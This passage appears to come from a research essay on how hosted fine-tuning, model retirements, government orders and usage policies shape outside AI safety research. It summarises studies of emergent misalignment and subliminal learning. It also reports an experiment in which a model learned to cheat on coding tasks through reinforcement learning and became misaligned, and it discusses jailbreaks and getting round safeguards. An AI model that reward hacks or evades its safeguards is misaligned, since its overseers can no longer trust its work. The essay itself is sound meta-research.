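The reversal curse is a good example. Within about two months, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traced part of the problem to the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Llama learned by predicting the next token, while GLM, another open-weight model, learned by filling in gaps in a text. On a test of reversed facts, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. Changing how Llama was tuned raised its score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta intervened earlier, training models on every text twice, once forwards and once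 in reverse with names kept intact. This largely solved the problem. An OpenAI customer could have done neither, because the company's fine-tuning service fixed the objective and started from a finished model.

Finding out how fine-tuned models come to describe their own habits required access to their activations, which researchers don't have for GPT-4o. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risky-choice experiment on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B. They trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter in a single layer, about the smallest change the method allows, and the model still described itself correctly every time. They got the same result when they replaced the adapter with one fixed vector added to the model's activations. In a single Qwen model, the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were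 nearly unrelated. The model seems to learn a separate piece of self-description with each habit, and it showed no sign in these experiments of a general ability to inspect itself.

Subliminal learning is a more awkward case, because the effect may depend on the fine-tuning method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, and varied the rank of the adapter. The untuned model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After tuning, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they tuned all the weights without an adapter, the effect disappeared for every animal they tried. The effect also depended on the system prompt. When they trained the rank-32 model with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with none, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of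 its answers.

Whether the original result with GPT-4.1 depends on LoRA in the same way is unknown. Nief and colleagues worked only with open-weight models because OpenAI gives no details of its tuning procedure. If it does depend on LoRA, the service influenced the findings themselves, by offering only a method under which the effect was easy to see. (An artefact of that method could still matter in practice, since OpenAI's business customers used the same service.)

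Research on earlier stages of training was also out of reach. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model partway through its development on documents about AI systems behaving badly. The model became less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training that taught it to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. An outsider who fine-tunes a finished model cannot study this question, because the earlier stages are already over.

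The contrast is clearest in reinforcement learning, because outsiders and a company studied nearly the same question in the same year. Taylor and colleagues wrote examples of an assistant cheating on its tasks and trained models to imitate them. Anthropic's researchers first gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, through prompts or specially written documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat on those tasks and became misaligned in other ways. Although the model was given knowledge of ways to cheat, Anthropic's version is closer to how the problem would arise in practice, because training rewarded the model's own attempts at cheating instead of giving it examples to copy. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning was too limited for this kind of training.

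### Did price decide the question or only the method?

When researchers mention money, it is mostly to explain the details of an experiment. Berglund and colleagues note that they tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining "for cost reasons". Treutlein and colleagues tuned GPT-4 fewer times than GPT-3.5 to save money, and left it out of a task with 96,000 training examples. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the researchers paid $37.95 to tune GPT-4o mini on one public dataset and $17.42 on another, so they trained several copies only on the cheaper one.

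These are decisions about how, or how thoroughly, to study something. None of the researchers reports giving up a question because hosted tuning could not answer it. This is only weak evidence that none did, because people seldom write papers about projects they did not start. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) describes one case in which researchers kept their question after a provider refused a job. They wanted to tune GPT-4.1 as a monitor that would spot unsafe answers in advance, but OpenAI's moderation rules did not allow it. They instead used prompted OpenAI models, a small open model that they tuned themselves, and a classifier that read a model's activations.

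The reversal curse also looks like a question that would have come up without cheap fine-tuning. Two other groups reported it within weeks of Berglund and colleagues, using entirely different kinds of access to models. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their own models from scratch and published a few days after Berglund and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues, at Anthropic, estimated how much individual training texts influenced the company's private models. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI's prices led any of the three groups to the finding.

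Emergent misalignment fits the steering argument better. Evans told Filan that nobody had noticed the effect before November 2024, although it was not hard to find and OpenAI could probably have found it in the original GPT-4. So people with complete access to stronger models had missed it. The group that found it had spent two years on the one kind of experiment open to it, and could add another dataset or a few more questions for very little money. One accidental discovery does not prove much, but cheap experiments make such discoveries more likely.

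Hosted tuning was also probably not the cheapest option for long. Soligo (2025) studied emergent misalignment in open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and reports that tuning took between a few minutes and an hour on a single chip. At the rental prices of the time, that came to a few dollars a run, roughly a tenth of the cost of a run on GPT-4o. For the extra money, OpenAI's customers got a stronger model and less trouble. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* gives both as reasons for starting with OpenAI. It says the API would probably be easier for anyone without "lots of experience with open models", and that the strongest effect so far was in GPT-4o. This is the most direct explanation any of these researchers give for choosing a closed model, and it treats price as a drawback.

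### Why others followed

The same list offered other researchers ideas under six headings, from new training data to the study of a model's internals, and the team had already put its code and data online. A survey of technical safety work in 2025 lists 17 papers on emergent misalignment, out of about 220 entries on understanding and controlling the behaviour of current models. Emergent misalignment had been a topic for less than a year, but the survey lists as many papers on it as on monitoring models' written reasoning. The survey links to the list of open problems as the start of a new research agenda.

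The comments under the list suggest that people wanted to study the result and used whatever they could get. One reader tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash through its tuning service, ran each of a few prompts five times, and saw no misalignment. Another borrowed a chip from a friend for a few weeks and found that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model gave misaligned answers a third as often as the 32-billion-weight version. A third tuned Llama 3.3 70B and got one extremely misaligned answer about a worldwide surveillance state, but none of the next 1,000 answers to the same prompt was as bad. These attempts probably sent some people back to GPT-4o, where the effect was easy to reproduce.

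Later researchers sometimes chose a model because earlier ones had used it. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to recognise their own writing and found that this made them less prone to emergent misalignment. They say they picked their three models mainly to allow comparison with earlier work and to cover different kinds of access. They included Qwen2.5-32B because the original study and several others had used it. GPT-4.1 was the largest frontier model that the public could tune through OpenAI, and the researchers ran some of their experiments on that model alone. It was more than a year old by then, so a decision OpenAI made in April 2025 was still shaping experiments in June 2026, though the open-weight Qwen model had become a standard in the same way.

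Access to fine-tuning cannot explain why some results attracted wide interest and others did not. *Looking Inward* and *Emergent Misalignment* came from the same small group of researchers, and both relied on fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Evans told Filan that the second was easier to explain in a tweet, and that its result surprised researchers whom the team had asked for predictions before publishing. He thought an earlier paper, *Taken out of context*, was also good but hard to summarise. Readers of all three papers could have bought the same fine-tuning service, so the difference in their interest must have come from the findings.

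Some researchers studying emergent misalignment, a topic that commercial fine-tuning helped make popular, want to stop relying on the providers altogether. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, by someone who led a group of students through such experiments, proposes using small open models and a fixed test, so that a student can try an idea without access to a frontier model or "a disappearing API snapshot".

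### The growth of interpretability

A count from 2026 suggests that work needing a model's weights has not lost ground, as it probably would have if cheap hosted tuning had steered the field as a whole. Its compilers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety papers and sorted these into 17 subfields. The table shows some of the subfields, with a rough guide to the access that each kind of work needs.

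| Subfield | Papers | Share | Access usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | Weights and activations |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | Control of the training method |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 12.8% | Prompting, often gradients |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12.3% | Mostly prompting |
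| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | Prompting or fine-tuning |
| Model organisms (models that researchers train to have a fault) | 5 | 0.2% | Fine-tuning |

Interpretability became the largest subfield in 2023, the year OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning. Model organisms, the category that best describes the experiments by Evans and others, accounts for five papers in eight years.

That figure certainly undercounts this line of work. The count put each paper under only one heading, but the conference version of *Emergent Misalignment* could have gone under several, because its abstract covers fine-tuning, deception and automated tests. The count also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears first or exclusively. But no plausible correction would bring data-to-behaviour experiments close to interpretability's 657 papers.

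The count also shows how few safety researchers the steering argument could apply to. The argument was about fellows and small non-profits with little money, and in 2026 only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the compilers could retrieve had a traceable link to a safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth has come from university groups and others outside those circles. Many of them have their own chips and engineers, so they had less need for OpenAI's service.

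Interpretability research also became cheap in these years, because companies released small open-weight models whose internals a student can examine on a single chip. Low cost may well have drawn people into that field too. If so, a weaker form of the argument still holds, in which cost influences research generally and hosted fine-tuning was one of several inexpensive options.

### Mentors, funders and the questions themselves

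The simplest rival explanation for the line of experiments is that Evans wanted to do them. Evans's name is on the whole series, and the interest in what models know and conceal is older than the service for GPT-3.5. Evans also told Filan of having hoped for years to produce a result like emergent misalignment, in which a model goes wrong without anyone intending it. Fellowships offer a rough comparison. Scholars in MATS have about the same stipend and the same few months whoever supervises them, yet those who work with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind mostly do interpretability on open-weight models, while those with Evans tuned GPT-4o. The difference between them is the mentor. (Scholars do apply to particular mentors, so some of it may be the scholars' own taste.)

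But mentors have to work with the tools available, and their interests are hard to separate from those tools. Someone who has learned over several projects to get surprising results from a tuning service will tend to think of more questions that suit it. The step from self-description to emergent misalignment happened this way. So did the step to subliminal learning, if we count it as a descendant of an experiment in the emergent misalignment paper, in which the group tuned models on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

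Funders probably explain less. Open Philanthropy supported the three earliest papers in the series, but the conference count found it acknowledged in 120 safety papers on all kinds of subjects, more than ten times as many as any other charitable funder. Since that money went to nearly every approach, it cannot explain why one of them flourished. OpenAI's credits are different. A group could spend them only on OpenAI's models, so they lowered the price only of experiments that its service allowed. Two of the papers acknowledge such credits, but both groups could still choose open-weight models, because they also had computing support from the Center for AI Safety.

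The questions were also worth studying in their own right. Companies and their customers tune models all the time, so it is useful to know that a narrow dataset can change a model's character, or that training on harmless-looking numbers can pass a preference from one model to another. A safety researcher with unlimited computing power would have had reason to study both, but would probably have moved on to causes sooner and trained models in more realistic ways.

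On this evidence, hosted fine-tuning strongly affected which models small groups studied and how fully they could explain what they saw. It had some effect on what they found by accident. Little suggests that it drew many people away from questions they would otherwise have pursued.

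## When a provider withdraws a model or service

Researchers could move from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI kept adding newer models to its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that the service would end, and after 14 January 2027 it will no longer offer any of the service's models, fine-tuned or not.

What a researcher loses depends on whether they want to rerun an experiment, extend one, or start using the service. Rerunning an experiment exactly means training the same snapshot on the same file with the same settings, and checking that the results match the published numbers. Extending it means adding something the first researchers left out, such as a control dataset or new questions for already tuned models. Emergent misalignment was discovered this way, when Betley put open-ended questions to models that the group had trained for another paper. Starting requires that new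 customers can still buy a training job.

A provider can withdraw part of a service and keep the rest. If it closes the service to new customers, existing customers can still rerun and extend their work. If it stops all training but keeps tuned models running, their owners can still ask them new questions, but nobody can repeat the training.

### Codex in 2023

Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write code and had offered as a free, limited beta since 2021. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would close access that Thursday. The newsletter AI Snake Oil, in *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, counted 96 preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. This count is only a rough guide to how many papers the closure affected, because the search missed papers published elsewhere and some of those it found may have mentioned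 Codex without relying on it.

The newsletter's main argument was that withdrawing a model makes published results harder to check. Small changes in a model can have large effects, so a researcher who repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different answer can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differ. Once the original model is gone, a failed replication is much weaker evidence against a finding, and a successful one no longer confirms exactly what the paper reported.

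OpenAI partly reversed its decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company hadn't realised how much people liked Codex and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Researchers had to apply through a form. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI had not explained who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and had promised access only "for a limited period of time". That period seems to have been a little over nine months, since OpenAI later listed a second shutdown date for the main Codex model, 4 January 2024.

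OpenAI's spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, replied to critics that Codex had always been a free beta with tight limits on use. That is a fair answer to a business that built a product on Codex, but it doesn't help anyone trying to check a published paper. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision a strategic mistake because it shook customers' confidence just as competitors were appearing. OpenAI now promises minimum notice periods. Preview models also get notice, but it can be short, and OpenAI gives two weeks as an example. These promises help researchers too, although OpenAI presents them as time for customers to test and move their applications.

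On 4 January 2024, after about six months' notice, OpenAI shut down every model that customers had tuned through its first fine-tuning service. These presumably included the GPT-3 models behind *The Reversal Curse*. Researchers lost those exact models but could continue their work by fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

Losses of this kind have since become common. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) compared 74,029 papers on language technology with the providers' lists of retired models. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% had used at least one that was no longer running by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from these companies had been shut down. The true figures are probably higher, because authors gave an exact snapshot in only 14% of cases and many names were too vague to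 match with a date. The count was also made before OpenAI shut down its last GPT-4 snapshots in October. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common closed models, appearing in about 6,500 papers each.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports a median of 538 days between a biomedical paper's publication and the retirement of the model it used. But keeping every model available would not make all this work reproducible. Dong and colleagues cite a study of 85 papers that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be fully reproduced, and retired models were only one of the reasons.

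### The closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

The end of fine-tuning is a larger loss than the end of Codex, because it removes a kind of experiment as well as particular models. OpenAI is closing the service in stages, while retiring the underlying models on a separate timetable:

| Date | What ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that had never run one | None |
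| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days | 8 weeks |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini | 6 months |
| 6 January 2027 | All new training jobs | 8 months |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their tuned versions | 3 months |

The May restriction took effect on the day OpenAI announced it, so newcomers could not secure continued access by running a first job beforehand. A fellowship scholar might still have been able to work through the account of a mentor's organisation, but a student working alone or a newly founded non-profit did not have that option. The remaining months of the service were therefore most useful to established groups.

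The July restriction affected groups that were between projects. A team that had last used its tuned models in April and was waiting for reviews of its paper lost the right to train another control. As written, the rule would have kept the account eligible if the team had sent one prompt to an old tuned model in May or June. The prompt would have cost almost nothing, but somebody had to know about the rule and remember it.

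On 23 October, researchers lost the tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models behind *Connecting the Dots*, among others. Reinforcement fine-tuning also ended in practice that day, when o4-mini closed. Users in the forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini* noted that OpenAI offered the method only for o4-mini. Outsiders had been able to use the method for less than eighteen months.

OpenAI told customers in an email, quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, that active customers could run training jobs "through January 6, 2027". A model trained on that last day will work for eight days, because every model that customers can still tune shuts down on 14 January. A group with a test ready to run could probably put its planned questions to two dozen tuned models within a week, but it would have very little time to follow up surprising answers.

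OpenAI had told customers that their fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the base models. In May this sounded reassuring, because OpenAI had set no retirement date for most of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. One participant in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noticed that the GPT-4.1 series was not on the list of models due for retirement, and expected six months' notice when it was added.

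### Why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months' notice

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving users three months' notice. On the same web page, it promises at least six months' notice for "generally available" models. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for website owners from the trade blog Digital Matters, pointed out the discrepancy and noted that OpenAI had given no reason for it.

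The policy allows shorter notice in some cases. OpenAI promises only three months for image models and for specialised variants, such as those built for coding or for its chat product, and less for models with "preview" in the name. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fit none of these descriptions. OpenAI can also withdraw a model sooner when "safety or compliance concerns" require it, but it cited none in the October notice.

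OpenAI still generally gave six months' notice. On 1 October, two weeks before the GPT-4o notice, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. It also gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. GPT-4o was not the only exception, since some older speech models got about fourteen weeks, but it was far more widely used in research than they were.

The retirement dates for the last tunable models and the training service are only eight days apart. OpenAI may have wanted to switch off the whole system at about the same time, but this is a guess. The promised six months would have kept the models running until mid-April. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January date on 4 December.

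OpenAI has also changed its policy. In August 2026, it still promised to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance forced an early retirement. By mid-November, it had removed that sentence and added image models to the three-month group. Researchers who plan around the published notice periods therefore face the risk that a provider can change them during a project.

### A project from September to February

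Suppose that a group with an active account began a six-month project on 1 September 2026, to find out whether a certain kind of training data makes GPT-4.1 deceptive. (OpenAI's own Safety Fellowship for outside researchers has similar dates, 14 September to 5 February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.)

On the first day, the group knew that it had to finish training by 6 January. It had good reason to think that its tuned models would outlast the project, because GPT-4.1 had no retirement date. Even if OpenAI had announced one that day, six months' notice would have kept the model running until 1 March. A sensible plan was to try out ideas on the cheap GPT-4.1 nano in September and October, do the main training between November and early January, and test the models and write the paper in January and February.

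The pilot models stopped working on 23 October, which the group could have known since April. The notice of 14 October disrupted the project more, because the group could still train until 6 January but now had to finish all its testing by 14 January, with Christmas and New Year in between. It would then have no model to study for the last 45 days, a quarter of the project. If it was also using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 mini to grade answers, it would lose its grader on the same day.

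The group's best response would be to bring the main training forward, ask as many questions as it could before 14 January, and save everything. For example, 5,000 answers of 200 tokens from each of 24 tuned models would come to 24 million tokens, or roughly 100 megabytes of text, which is easy to store. The group would find it much harder to guess in December what a reviewer will ask in April. The paper on emergent misalignment took eleven months to go from preprint to publication in Nature, and the researchers could still use GPT-4o throughout. If a reviewer asked this group for another experiment on GPT-4.1, the model would already have been withdrawn.

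A group that had never used the service could not have begun this project. If its question was about language models in general, it could have used an open-weight model from the start, and by September 2026 that would have been the safer choice for the first group too.

### OpenAI's reason and what it leaves out

OpenAI explained the closure in an email that Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". It also confirmed that it would not add new models to the service while winding it down.

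This is a plausible account of what businesses want. A clear prompt is now enough for the uses of fine-tuning that OpenAI advertised at launch, such as setting a chatbot's language or tone. It is also enough for some research uses, such as getting a model to flag unsafe answers.

But the explanation doesn't cover researchers who fine-tune models to study the effects of training. A prompt can get GPT-5.5 to write insecure code or play a villain, but the model is then following instructions. Emergent misalignment appears without any such instruction, and researchers have to change the model's weights to study it. A prompt cannot show how a model would have generalised from training, however well the model follows instructions. The research is also more useful on newer models, because companies still train them and need to know what the training does.

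OpenAI may have had other reasons. Running many models is expensive, and one participant in the forum discussion guessed that the company was short of chips. There is no evidence that the company meant to stop alignment research. Researchers were probably too small a group of customers to affect the decision much.

OpenAI lists no exemption for researchers, but it says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging "dedicated capacity" through its sales team. It gives no price and does not say whether this applies to fine-tuned models. Reserving machines for one customer would tend to bring back the fixed costs that hosted fine-tuning had removed.

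Researchers do not seem to have protested nearly as much as they did in the Codex dispute. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer worried about having wasted money on tuned models, and another regretted that OpenAI's remaining products had "no aspect of machine learning experimentation". The response may have been quieter because OpenAI gave longer notice, or because much of the work on emergent misalignment had already moved to open-weight models by 2026. The people who lost most may also never have used the service, and so had no work in progress to defend.

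### Withdrawal on a government's order

A provider may also have to withdraw a model that it wants to keep selling. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic had released the two models to the public only days earlier, according to Matt O'Brien's Associated Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

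The government was concerned that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find security flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor, and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also agreed to give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release.

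For a project that used Fable 5 only to write data or code, the suspension was a short interruption, and another Anthropic model could probably have replaced it. The suspension was more serious for anyone studying Fable 5 itself, because the service had changed when it returned. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that Fable 5 would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A researcher who compared Fable 5's coding behaviour before and after the suspension might therefore be comparing two different models under the same name.

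The government also affected who got early access to a new model. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners that the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien reports that the company called this temporary and expected to widen access within weeks.

A provider's notice policy offers no protection against such an order, because the company has to comply when it arrives. Independent funding and an employer outside the industry don't help a researcher either. Dong and colleagues mention the Fable suspension in arguing that countries should consider developing their own AI models. They also point out that nobody can remotely withdraw or alter weights that a researcher has already downloaded.

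### What survives a shutdown

The training data and the researchers' own code normally survive, and for many purposes they are enough. Anyone can still download the insecure-code file and train another model on it, but the result can be hard to interpret. Training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4.1 but not the open-weight Qwen3-32B, so someone who tried only the Qwen model in 2027 would see no effect and could not return to GPT-4.1 to check whether the original report was wrong.

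This doubt doesn't apply to emergent misalignment, because several groups replicated it on GPT-4o while they still could, and others found it in large open-weight models. A less famous result may never have been checked this way, and although its data will survive, the part of the experiment that ran on OpenAI's systems will be lost. For example, unless OpenAI discloses how it fine-tuned GPT-4.1, outsiders will probably never learn whether subliminal learning in that model depended on LoRA.

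Researchers can prepare for a model's retirement. Dong and colleagues propose that every paper using a hosted model include the saved outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report how it performed, or else state that exact replication will become impossible. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) similarly recommends at least one open baseline in every study of a closed model. Most of the fine-tuning papers by Evans and others already included one. An open baseline is most useful when the effect appears in both models. If it appears only in the closed model, readers know that the models differ but can't investigate why once the closed model is withdrawn. The insecure-code effect, for example, did not appear in Qwen3-32B.

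A second reply to these worries is that old models stop mattering, which is partly true. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and once businesses lose access too, it will matter much less whether GPT-4o in particular can turn harmful. Research on language models in general can move on to newer ones. It did so when OpenAI closed its GPT-3 tuning service, and the field probably lost little.

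This time, OpenAI offers no newer model to fine-tune. It recommends replacing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, which customers can only prompt. Old models are also useful for comparison. To learn whether emergent misalignment gets worse as models improve, researchers need to run the same tests on several generations, including tests that nobody has invented yet. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic lists restrictions on research among the downsides of retiring a model and says there is still much to learn from comparing past models with current ones.

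In the same document, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It said it could not keep them all in service because the cost grows roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but noted the risk in tying it to the company's survival. He suggested arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic closed.

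Preserving the weights prevents a permanent loss but doesn't give researchers access in the meantime. Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. The company intends to approve requests "liberally", according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but has not promised to keep every later model available in this way.

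Neither arrangement would help much with the experiments that OpenAI's closure affects. Anthropic's promise covers the models that the company releases or uses heavily itself, with no mention of versions that customers have fine-tuned. Researchers could not repeat the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o unless OpenAI restored the fine-tuning service, even if the company kept the model's weights permanently and one day let them prompt it again.

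## When the provider sets the rules for research

While a model is still on sale, its provider also decides what customers may do with it. A researcher who opens an ordinary account accepts the same standard contract as a business building a chatbot. That contract suits alignment research badly because many experiments consist of getting a model to misbehave, which providers write their rules to prevent.

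### What a researcher agrees to

OpenAI's services agreement covers payment, suspension and disputes, while its separate usage policies list forbidden uses. The latest version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026. It prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", along with uses such as weapons development and real-money gambling. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), from October of that year, already banned unsolicited safety testing.

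OpenAI defines neither phrase in the policies. Read broadly, "safety testing" covers a great deal of alignment research, including asking a tuned model what it would do as ruler of the world, a test that OpenAI didn't request. The phrase could also cover only attacks on OpenAI's live products. This narrower reading seems more likely, since the same policies allow "research" and "model evaluation and benchmarking". But OpenAI decides which reading applies, and a researcher may find out only after running the experiment.

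The ban on circumventing safeguards more clearly rules out jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. It might also cover fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing harmful requests, a common way to measure how fragile safety training is.

OpenAI also restricts what researchers may do with a model's answers. Its services agreement of May 2025 barred customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's. A revised agreement has applied since 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, so some clauses may now read differently. Under the more detailed usage policies of November 2026, customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training data, score answers or filter examples for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's. This applies even if somebody else does the training,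 and even if the customer first collected the answers for an evaluation.

Most small alignment experiments are probably safe from this rule. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to give bad medical advice is no substitute for ChatGPT. Graders are a harder case. Suppose a group has GPT-4.1 score 10,000 answers, then trains a small open-weight model to give the same scores. That model is literally a substitute for an OpenAI model, because the group no longer needs OpenAI for grading. Under the 2025 agreement, customers could train models that classify data, but only if they did not distribute them. The group could perhaps use such a grader itself, but it couldn't publish the weights. The main reason for building the grader would be to let others use it to check the group's results.

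The agreement also forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of OpenAI's services and systems, so a researcher who tests whether OpenAI's fine-tuning uses LoRA might be breaking the contract. The 2026 usage policies add a ban on extracting "protected reasoning" by getting round safeguards. Researchers who want to compare a model's full written reasoning with its behaviour must therefore work with what OpenAI chooses to show, or use an open-weight model.

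One clause bars each side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. Read literally, it could cover a paper that thanks OpenAI for credits, as many do, or a blog post complaining about a suspended account. It looks like an ordinary rule against using a business partner's name in advertising, and it doesn't stop anyone from publishing results about a model.

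Other providers have set similar limits. By 2023 Anthropic's usage policy ruled out "adversarial testing". In 2025 Anthropic and Google also barred customers from using their services to build competing models. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that companies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. A researcher who disliked OpenAI's rules could not have avoided such limits by switching to another large closed provider.

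### Suspension, and rules that change

The May 2025 agreement let OpenAI suspend a customer who broke any of its policies. OpenAI promised "reasonable efforts" to give notice first, but could suspend without notice where reasonably necessary. It would then work with the customer to restore access once it had verified that the customer had fixed the problem.

These terms were stricter than the ones they replaced. The older contract, OpenAI's *Business terms*, let the company suspend customers for "repeated or material violations", but required it to make reasonable efforts to let them resolve the matter first. This matters for research because a single experiment can produce thousands of bad answers in an afternoon. Under the older terms, a research group might have had a chance to explain itself before losing access to its account.

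The customer is usually an organisation, so one person's experiment can put colleagues' access at risk. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system for GPT-5 in which businesses label each user with an identifier. OpenAI can block a single identifier, mainly over suspicious biology or chemistry requests, and cannot currently unblock one. After repeated violations, the whole organisation can lose access. In a university laboratory with a shared account, a student testing dangerous prompts could cause everyone to lose access, including people who only use the model to grade essays.

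A customer who disputes a suspension can appeal to OpenAI, and after that must normally go to private arbitration. In most cases neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so the limit would be zero for a group that works entirely on free credits.

OpenAI can also change its rules. Under the 2025 agreement, it must give thirty days' notice of changes that it judges will materially affect customers, while other changes apply as soon as it posts them. Anyone who keeps using the service accepts the new version. OpenAI posted its latest usage policies on 21 October 2026 and put them into force thirty days later, so a six-month project that began on 1 September came under new rules before its halfway point. Most changes don't apply to individually signed orders that predate the notice. A small group that signed up on the website doesn't have this protection,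 and its only remedy is to stop using the service.

### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. Software companies already made similar promises, called safe harbours, to people who look for security flaws. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter.

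The team compared seven companies on eight criteria. "Deeper access" here means anything beyond a model's final output, such as the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The last three columns show whether a company disclosed how it enforced its rules, explained penalties to users, and let them appeal.

| Company | API or open weights | Deeper access | Researcher programme | Bug bounty | Safe harbour | Enforcement process | Reasons | Appeals |
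|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
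| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

No company fully met the criteria for offering a safe harbour, giving reasons for its decisions or allowing appeals. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered conventional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this discretion the most important thing to change, because a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it whenever it dislikes the research.

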